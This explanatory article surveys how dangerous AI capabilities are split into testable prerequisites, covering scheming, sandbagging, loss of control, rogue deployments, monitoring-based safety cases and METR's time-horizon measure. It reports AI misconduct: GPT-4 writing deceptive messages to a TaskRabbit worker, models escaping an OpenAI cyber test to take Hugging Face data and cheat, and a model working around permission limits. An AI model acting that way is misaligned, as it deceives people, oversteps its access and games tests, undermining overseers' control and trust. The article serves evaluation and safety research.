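# Breaking dangerous AI capabilities into prerequisites: how the parts are measured and which to test first

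## Why dangerous AI capabilities are tested in parts

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluation groups run these tests on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. They have to test because a model acquires its abilities in training instead of having them programmed by hand. Its developers find out what it can do when they test it, "and sometimes not even then", as Barnett and Thiergart write in *Declare and Justify* (2024).

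Many of these abilities are impossible to test whole. Evaluators won't let a model attack a real power grid, for example, to see whether it can bring the grid down. Instead, they break the ability into parts, such as planning, using software tools or working for days without help, and test those. The target capability is the whole dangerous ability that the tests are meant to help assess. A component is any part of it, whether a skill, a stage of a plan or a condition that has to hold. A prerequisite is a component that the target capability requires, and a precursor test is a test of a component that should give warning before the target capability appears.

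*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses test results. Staff work out the plausible routes by which someone could use a model to cause severe harm, then choose tasks that capture the abilities those routes require. They try to get the model to score highly and compare its score with a level fixed in advance. If the score is high, the company has to put protections in place, such as tighter security, restricted access and monitoring. If the score is low, the company can argue that the model lacks the ability and does not need those protections. Results are typically used in this second way, which is awkward because inability is much harder to show than ability.

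### What the tests measure

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as something a system can do, including how competently the system does it and under what conditions. Finding an unknown flaw in software is an example. Propensity is how inclined a model is to do something it can do. A model that could write a convincing scam email but declines to has the capability without the propensity.

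Capability tests deliberately set propensity aside. When Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, had GPT-4 attempt a mock phishing attack (a fake message that tricks someone into giving up a password), the model refused ten times during the run. The testers overwrote the refusals and continued the run to see what the model could do if it were willing. This approach is cautious. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own.

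An affordance is a tool, permission or resource that the people who run a deployed AI system give it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists internet access, the ability to run code and the ability to prompt other AI systems. A model with a cloud computing account poses a different risk than it does in a customer-service chat window, even though its capabilities are the same.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers found that getting it to reason step by step significantly improved its results, so anyone who had tested it earlier had underestimated it. Success on a task shows that a model has the ability, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it poorly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic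 risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

Uplift is how much a model improves on what a person or group could do without it. If novices who use a model get further with a laboratory plan than novices who have only a search engine, the difference is the uplift. Writers differ on whether uplift studies count as capability evaluations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because uplift studies measure the effect of the model's help on people. Barnett and Thiergart include uplift studies among capability evaluations.

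A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. One example is a small group with undergraduate science training, a modest budget and a chatbot trying to make a known pathogen. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. In the version of its policy quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

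### Why not test the whole thing

The most obvious reason is that testing a dangerous capability in full could itself cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so. Even modest trials affect real people. During the testing of GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the phishing trial, Kinniment and colleagues used a real student as the target, with the student's consent, but intercepted the model's messages and acted out the student's replies themselves. Splitting a task into parts lets people intervene before the model's actions affect anyone outside the test. Some risk remains, because a good set of test questions about weapons is also good material for training a model to answer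 them.

Cost is another reason to test in parts. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited proposals for new tests, with typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. It wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Nobody can run such tests on every version of every model. One of its hopes was that evaluators could use results from cheap tests of simple abilities to decide when to pay for the expensive ones.

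Some harms also become visible only when it is too late to act. Loss of control is the clearest case. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Evaluators therefore cannot test for it by letting it happen and then undoing it. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that society cannot wait for a severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. Evaluators can instead look for the abilities that loss of control would require. Broadly, these are evading oversight, carrying out long plans in messy surroundings, and resisting other people's efforts to regain control. Experts do not agree on the exact combination of abilities or the level required, so any list is provisional.

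Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had shown rudimentary forms of several of these abilities in laboratory settings, but that the systems of the time could not use them together, in sequence and over long periods. They based that judgement on agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) that could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, and it has become dated as agents have improved. A loss of control would also require a tendency to use the abilities harmfully and a deployment that gave the system the opportunity.

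Decision-makers also want early warning of dangerous capabilities, because a developer that learns a model has crossed a threshold on the day it crosses has no time left to build safeguards. When evaluators judge an existing model, they test a part in place of a whole task they cannot stage. In the procedure Barnett and Thiergart describe for warning about a future model, evaluators identify abilities that should appear before the dangerous one and test for those, and if they find them, development or deployment stops until sufficient precautions are in place.

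Whether the warning comes in time depends on how AI progresses. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, since AI could speed up AI research. Barnett and Thiergart are more doubtful. They argue that nobody has a method for predicting the gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability, and that the two might arrive together if both result from some third factor. Both views could be right, because progress could be smooth on average while a particular precursor appears no earlier than the dangerous capability. Evaluators therefore have to establish case by case whether a precursor gives early warning, rather than infer it from gradual progress in general.

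### From extreme risks to company thresholds

A May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues did much to define the field. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and research institutes. They proposed extending existing model tests, which covered issues such as bias and truthfulness, to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They separated tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of a model's propensity to use them, and listed nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation. They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, despite their possible relevance, and expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. They acknowledged that testing would miss some dangers, especially routes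 to harm that nobody had thought of.

ARC Evals, a team that later became the independent organisation METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. The fuller study by Kinniment and colleagues, dated December 2023, examined "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a system to earn money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan fails. The team wrote 12 tasks, all easier than the full capability, rather than trying to stage the whole thing. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to the phishing attack, and the team reasoned that any system with the full capability could almost certainly do most or all of them. Four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest tasks. The phishing run took more than a hundred actions, and the agent spent some of them researching a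 different person with the same name as its target.

The team concluded that those four agents were far from the target capability. It declined to conclude the same about the next generation of models, or about the models underlying the four agents, since better software around them or further training might produce stronger agents. The tests came into wider use during 2024. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) records that Anthropic judged the autonomy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly by whether it could fix a bug or add a feature in an unfamiliar codebase. The British and American AI safety institutes ran METR's tasks, along with biology and cybersecurity tests, on that model and on OpenAI's o1 before release.

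Meanwhile, companies were tying safeguards to the results. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities would trigger which protections, in September 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. The details differ by company. OpenAI, for example, will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds.

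This made ambiguous test results more consequential. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models could do so.

### The thief and the vault

Pistillo and Stix, who work at the evaluation group Apollo Research, use a burglary to explain why dangerous capabilities are tested in parts. A thief who wants to break into a vault needs locksmithing skills, which include skill with tools, technical knowledge of lock mechanisms, precision and steady hands. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Pistillo and Stix call these "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which the action is impossible, and they order them by how close they are to the danger. Someone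 who watched the thief learn these skills would have plenty of warning before the theft.

If a thief can't pick locks, the bank is safe from him only if there is no other way in. He might bribe the manager or hire a locksmith. Similarly, Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a skill that a model lacks. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a model's failure on one part is reassuring only if that part is necessary for the harm. They think evaluators could perhaps justify calling a part necessary for human misuse, if they understand the routes to harm as well as the criminals do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might take a route no human would think of.

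A model that passes a test for every part of a dangerous task may still fail at the whole task. Agents in 2023 often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, then failed when something went wrong in the middle of a complex task. Open Philanthropy asked for tests in which a high score requires a model to work out the necessary subtasks and chain them together unsupervised, which implies that passing separate tests isn't enough to show that a model can do this. Still, passing every test is reason to take precautions before a model has completed the whole task. Testing the parts therefore leaves open whether there is a way around a part that a model fails, and how much of the dangerous capability a model has shown when it passes them all.

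## Three ways to break a capability into parts

What a failed test means for the whole capability depends on how the parts fit together. In the vault burglary, the thief needs some parts all at once, while others can stand in for one another. Safety engineers draw the difference with "and" links and "or" links:

```
Empty the vault: needs ALL of
  - get into the building
  - open the vault: needs ANY ONE of
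      - pick the lock: needs ALL of
          tools, knowledge of locks, steady hands
      - bribe the manager
      - hire a locksmith
  - get away with the contents
```

An "and" link fails if any part below it fails, so a thief with shaky hands can't pick the lock. An "or" link fails only if every part below it fails, so he can still bribe the manager. Steady hands are therefore a prerequisite for picking the lock but not for emptying the vault. Getting into the building is a prerequisite for the whole job because every route requires it.

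If an evaluator forgets an alternative, such as the locksmith, a failed test will look more reassuring than it should. Forgetting a requirement, such as getting away afterwards, makes the danger look closer than it is. The first mistake is worse and harder to notice, because nobody tests a route that isn't in the drawing.

Evaluators of AI systems arrange the parts of a capability in three main ways. Some draw a graph of skills, which assumes harder skills depend on simpler ones. Some list the stages of a harmful plan, which assumes they know the steps the plan would follow. Others name conditions that must all hold at the same time, such as ability and inclination, which assumes they can judge each condition separately.

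### Skills that depend on other skills

Pistillo and Stix break a capability into skills. They drew inspiration from the event trees that engineers use in nuclear power. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and forks at each safety system according to whether that system works, until every branch ends in a safe shutdown or in damage. Pistillo and Stix adapt the idea loosely, linking skills by dependence instead of following events through time. A link means that nobody can have the harder skill without the simpler one.

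They call these skills precursory capabilities and place them in zones that darken towards a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Hand-eye coordination belongs in a pale zone because the thief also needs it for many innocent activities. Locksmithing is more specialised, so it belongs in a darker zone.

Pistillo and Stix's worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. At the pale end of the scale, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason that other parties have power over it, and then that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals. Near the red end, it can act on that reasoning, even under strong oversight. Some of these skills depend on earlier ones almost by definition. For instance, a model can't reason about the need to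 undermine other people's oversight if it can't reason that other people can affect it. Pistillo and Stix offer the sequence only as an illustration, and they recommend that later versions become a network, with arrows showing which skill leads to which.

Unlike the zones, neighbouring capability thresholds in company frameworks need not be causally connected. Companies listed some precursors, but their lists didn't match. For autonomy, Pistillo and Stix counted eight at Anthropic, seven at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind in 2024. They wanted the companies to agree on a single, complete breakdown.

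Pistillo and Stix also wanted the zones to determine who learns what, and when. Under their proposal, a company would tell a government AI safety institute about a precursor as soon as it found one in internal tests, before releasing the model. In 2024, outsiders usually learned of such results on release day or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o that May but didn't publish its system card, which reports the test results, until August. Pistillo and Stix chose the institutes because they have technical staff and do not compete with the companies. An institute would tighten its security as the findings approached the red line, classify them if necessary, and share them with institutes abroad that could protect them equally well.

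The proposal is strongest for the middle zones. Almost any current assistant can achieve goals and reason about itself to some degree, so an institute that received every pale-zone finding would get reports on nearly every new model and learn little from them. Findings near the red line are informative but leave less time to act. A useful early warning requires a skill that is specific enough to be informative and simple enough to appear well before the danger. Evaluators can record such a skill on the gradient, but they can't use the gradient to determine which skills qualify.

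### Stages in order

A sequence of stages describes what has to happen, rather than what someone has to be able to do. Security analysts call the sequence of steps in a cyberattack an attack chain. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models exploited an unknown software flaw, gained internet access, obtained higher privileges and moved across systems. They then got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Each step gave them access they needed for the next.

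Stages differ from skills in that a single skill, such as finding software flaws, may be used in several stages. An attacker can also fail at a stage on one attempt and succeed on the tenth, so an evaluator who divides a capability into stages has to ask how many attempts the attacker gets and whether a failure would expose the attacker.

Defenders can also break their own task into steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company would probably stop most reversible harms arising from the use of its models inside the company. A reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, sets out the argument in four steps. A model that acts harmfully will probably do so more than once, many of those attempts will probably happen where monitors can see them, staff will probably detect at least one, and they will then probably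 prevent the harm. All four steps have to succeed, just as every stage of an attack does. Because the argument relies on repeated attempts, it offers little assurance about an act that does irreversible damage the first time. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible threats.

A list of stages assumes that the attacker will follow a particular route. If the attacker finds a shortcut, failure at a skipped stage doesn't show that the attack would fail. Once evaluators know about the shortcut, they can add it as an "or" branch, but a single sequence can't include alternative routes.

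### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity, and they can clear someone who lacked any one of them. All three conditions have to hold at the same time, but none has to come first.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write a version of this idea as a product of probabilities:

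P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. A developer could therefore argue that a model is safe because it can't scheme, because it is unlikely to, or because its scheming would fail. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the argument. They don't expect anyone to put reliable numbers into it, and they warn that probabilities estimated with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. They also thought in 2024 that the science of alignment, which concerns whether a model's goals match its developers' intentions, was too young for the argument to rest mainly on the middle factor.

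METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* groups its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that AI agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed against the safeguards in place. METR applied these headings to a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored the models.

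METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. The companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of their private information, and METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. But METR tied the pilot to a period rather than a product launch, so it could examine models that the public had not seen. This partly provides the early disclosure that Pistillo and Stix wanted, although the information went to a private organisation.

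Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, divides the question in two. For a model to cause harm, it "must attempt the harmful action, and the action must succeed". The update has no separate heading for means. Evidence about capability is relevant to both parts, because a model's ability to act covertly affects whether testers would notice a bad inclination and whether monitors would catch a bad act.

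Anthropic applies this pair of conditions to a list of alternative pathways, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's systems. The conditions within a pathway are joined by "and" and the pathways by "or", so the company has to block every pathway but can block each one by breaking either condition. In its February *Risk Report* (2026) on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that a model could seriously damage safety research through poor work only by doing it very often, although each lapse would be simple. Against this, the company relied mainly on strong evidence that the model had no such inclination, and rated monitoring a weak protection. Targeted sabotage would take fewer but more complex actions, and Anthropic rated both protections against it as moderate.

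By April, some of these ratings had fallen. Confidence that the model would not start a persistent rogue deployment dropped from moderate to weak. Anthropic had seen the model work around obstacles to finish its tasks, and thought that in an extreme case it might set up such a deployment to avoid a limit on its permissions. In these assessments, excessive eagerness to finish a task would therefore be enough to count as a "motive", even without malice or a long-term plan.

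The conditions can also fail together. Balesni and colleagues' formula allows for this because each factor after the first is conditional on the one before, but an assessor may still count the same evidence twice. If a model is better at hiding its intentions, the evidence is weaker both that it has no bad intentions and that monitors would catch it. The August report therefore opens its argument with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that claim is wrong, several later claims lose much of their support, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that misbehaviour is rare.

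Sources differ somewhat on which condition contributes most to keeping risk low. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) discussed Anthropic's pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4 and found the usual division into capability, alignment and control inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. The two views are compatible if models can do damage when unmonitored but can't yet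 do it reliably when monitored.

The list of pathways may be incomplete too. The pilot had nine, the February report eight, the April update six and the August report eight again. The number varied partly because the April model was not on general release, so Anthropic left out harms that would arise from outside use. Anthropic calls the lists sufficiently representative rather than exhaustive, meaning that a strong case against each listed pathway should provide reasonably high assurance against the rest. The LessWrong guide calls the August argument for this unsatisfying, because it rests on Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways. That is a fair complaint, although it's hard to see what a conclusive argument would look like.

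### What a failed test rules out

Balesni and colleagues also describe how evaluators get from test results to a conclusion about the whole capability. They see four steps in most dangerous capability evaluations, even when the evaluators don't spell them out:

1. Draw a graph in which each point is a capability and each arrow shows that one capability depends on another or influences it.
2. Choose tasks that measure one or more of the capabilities.
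3. Run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. Combine those probabilities into one for the target capability.

In practice, evaluators rarely draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities. An arrow in the graph can stand for either dependence or influence, and the two support different conclusions. If a skill merely helps, a model without it may still reach the target capability, only more slowly or less often. Only failure on a required skill can rule the target out. The graph also has no loops, so it can't show two skills that strengthen each other.

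Even when the target capability does require a skill, evaluators can only infer that a model lacks the skill from its failure on some tasks. Several things have to be true before that failure means the model can't have the target capability.

The skill has to be necessary, but a skill on every route in the graph may still be avoidable by a route that nobody drew. Balesni and colleagues recommend consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the graph regularly, but they know of no agreed procedure for showing that it is complete. The tasks also have to cover every capability in the graph, unless the evaluators have good reason to think that poor results on the tasks they ran predict poor results on the rest. Such predictions are unreliable because ability on one task often doesn't carry over straightforwardly to a related one.

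The tasks must also be realistic enough for the results to hold in deployment. Realism is hardest to achieve for long tasks and for tasks that involve people and large systems. Some abilities might appear only when a model interacts with millions of users and other AI systems, which no test can reproduce. Balesni and colleagues expect the gap between tests and real use to widen as models take on more complex work.

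Finally, the model has to have performed close to its best. The familiar reason it might not is poor prompting, which evaluators can reduce with better tools, more attempts and further training. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with because a model that did badly on purpose would get the same score as one that couldn't do the task.

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging. Evaluators could show that it lacks the reasoning ability to sandbag. They can't use this argument when they are testing for that same ability, because a model that had it might hide it. They could instead monitor the model for signs that it intends to sandbag, which works only while its reasoning is visible. Or they could try to prevent sandbagging by training the model on examples of excellent performance on very similar tasks, which would make it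 hard for the model to feign inability afterwards.

Such training can itself lead evaluators to underestimate a model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a test of hard physics problems that a model could solve either with exact mathematics or by writing a simulation. If the training examples contain only exact solutions, a model that is much better at simulation will learn to avoid its best method and will score below its true ability, even though it is trying. They also suggest comparing models of increasing general ability and investigating any whose performance unexpectedly drops or levels off. This comparison works only if abilities grow predictably, but some seem to appear suddenly.

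An evaluator who was 90 per cent sure of each of four independent assumptions (necessity, coverage, realism and best effort) could be only about 66 per cent sure that all four held. If one of them failed, the model might still lack the capability, but the test would no longer show it.

Passing a separate test for each part doesn't show that a model has the whole capability, even if the graph of parts is perfect, because the tests don't cover the connections between parts. Capabilities also come in degrees, which a tree of yes-or-no parts hides. In early 2026, METR found that models could run a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. A single yes-or-no answer would have left out that distinction.

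### Who supplies the missing part

To check whether a part is necessary, an evaluator can imagine that the model lacks it and ask who or what else might supply it. Many apparent prerequisites fail this check. Balesni and colleagues treat the ability to reason about scheming as a prerequisite for all harm from a scheming model, since a model has to realise that scheming would serve its goals before it can adopt it as a strategy. But they also point out that a malicious person or another AI system could do the necessary reasoning instead, then train a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised itself.

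A prerequisite is therefore specific to a threat model. Evaluators who test whether a model can scheme by itself learn something about the risk that it will, but much less about the risk that someone will use it as a tool. The same graph can't cover both risks unless it includes the people and other systems involved.

Affordances raise the same problem. Balesni and colleagues warned in 2024 that a lack of affordances, such as internet access or permission to change certain files, would become a weaker argument for safety as models became more autonomous, because a capable enough system could obtain affordances that nobody meant to give it. In the Hugging Face incident, the models obtained the internet access that their testers had withheld. Inside companies, the argument often fails because staff grant the access themselves, since the model is useful. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos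 Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions in its six pathways, and that limited affordances alone could not rule out any of them.

For human misuse, Carter Musheno's CSIS article uses the metaphor of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how severe the outcome would be. The ladder is the actor's resources and expertise. Every actor, whether a state, a criminal group or a trained scientist, starts with some rungs, such as money, materials, staff or access. AI adds more by writing code, explaining a method or working out why something failed. The important measure is then how many rungs the actor still lacks.

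The same model can therefore bring one actor to the threshold of a dangerous capability and leave another far short of it. A chatbot that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges or nuclear material, but it might do more for a state that already has scientists, factories and a civilian nuclear industry. CSIS gives a biological example from August 2026, when researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This was a new level of capability, but reaching it took experts, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same models would have lacked most of what made the work succeed.

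CSIS recommends that every evaluation name the outcome, the actor and what the actor already has, then measure which bottleneck the model weakens, what human help is still needed and which physical constraints remain. Evaluators would then interpret a component test in light of the actor's skills and resources. A model that scores poorly on laboratory planning might still be dangerous if the actor can plan experiments but needs help writing the software. If the actor can't get the materials, even a model that scores well on every digital task might add little.

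The ladder picture has limits. It implies that enough of one prerequisite can make up for the lack of another, but no amount of advice will replace fissile material. It also shows only one route to a single gate, so it leaves out the "or" links. And it works better when a person carries out the steps than when a model acts alone. In cyberattacks, where every step takes place on computers, CSIS notes that models have already climbed much of the ladder by themselves. Evaluators can then no longer rely on what the actor lacks to keep the gate out of reach, and have to look more closely at what the model can do without help.

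## Planning, tool use, autonomy and other recurring components

The less a human attacker contributes, the more the danger depends on what the model can do unaided. Five abilities recur in many threat models: planning, tool use, working for long periods without help, situational awareness, and persuasion. None is harmful in itself, but each is a component of many target capabilities, so evaluators can learn something about several dangers from one test.

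### Planning

Planning means working out a sequence of steps toward a goal before acting. A model acting alone needs it to cause any harm that takes many dependent steps, such as breaking into a network or setting up copies of itself on rented machines. A model that only advises someone may need much less, since the person can do the planning.

A good test has to separate planning from memory, because a model may have read the solution to a similar problem. PlanBench, released by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in 2022, includes puzzles about stacking blocks. The tester gives the model the starting arrangement, the permitted moves and the goal, and the model writes a list of moves. A program simulates the moves and accepts the plan only if every move is legal and the blocks reach the goal. The tester then repeats the puzzles with the moves' names replaced by unrelated words. The logic stays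 the same, so a model that is really planning should do about as well as before. In 2024 the group found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved nearly all the original puzzles but only about half of the reworded ones.

These puzzles are much tidier than real projects because they come with a stated goal and a list of moves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included a more open-ended task for METR, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Much of that work is deciding what is worth doing. METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

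How much a model can work out without writing anything down also matters, because people who monitor models often rely on reading their written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, can probably solve about half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. This is only a rough guide to planning. The estimate draws on 37 sets of problems, ten of which the model solved with at least 98 per cent accuracy. To fit a curve, the testers added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed that the model would fail them all.

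### Using tools

Tool use means choosing and operating software, such as a web browser, a command line or a database, and responding sensibly to the results. A model needs it to carry out any harm itself. Without tools, it can explain how a network works but can't enter one. Evaluators supply the tools through a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output.

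Shunyu Yao and colleagues published a well-known test, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), in 2024. The model plays a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. It gets a rulebook and a set of functions for looking up and changing database records. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions that the agent can't see, such as to exchange one item and return another. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.

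The testers then run each task several times and count the tasks the model completes every time. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, completed fewer than half the tasks on a single attempt. It succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. Evaluators need both figures because only some attackers can try again after a failure.

By the second half of 2026, the leading models could use tools for much harder tasks than changing an airline booking. In the July incident involving Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's models chained tools together across several real systems.

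### Sustained autonomous work

METR's early protocol for testing autonomy covers systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. Such a system may still use people, for instance by hiring them. It also doesn't need goals of its own, because someone could steal a model and set it a harmful task. Autonomy matters for self-replication, automated AI research and large cyberattacks because, without it, the number of skilled people available limits how much harm anyone can do.

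Autonomy combines other components. To work alone for a day, a model has to plan the work, use tools, notice and fix its mistakes, and keep doing all of this reliably. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

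Error recovery can greatly increase how often a model finishes a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any error is fatal. The model will finish the task only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). If it can catch and repair nine in ten of its errors, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but modest progress on one component can still produce a large increase in autonomy, which an evaluator who tests only single steps could easily miss.

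A low autonomy score also doesn't show which component failed. METR's protocol therefore has someone read the record of each imperfect run to find out what went wrong, including whether the test itself was at fault.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's best-known measure of autonomy. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model can run. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

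METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
2. Staff connect the model to a scaffold and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks.
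3. They run the model six times on each task in a larger test set.
4. They check the runs for cheating, first with software and then by hand.
5. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and find where it crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 73 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27 per cent chance of completing a four-hour one.

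A model's results on individual tasks are less random than the formula suggests. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular harmful task of that length.

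Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November findings that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

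The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become 17 hours or 92.

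Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most. In METR's (2026) January task set, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and in its expanded November set, most of the human times were estimates. Having few hard tasks also makes it difficult to tell strong models apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR marked any result above 16 hours on the January set as unreliable.

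Not every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely increases as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then increases steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

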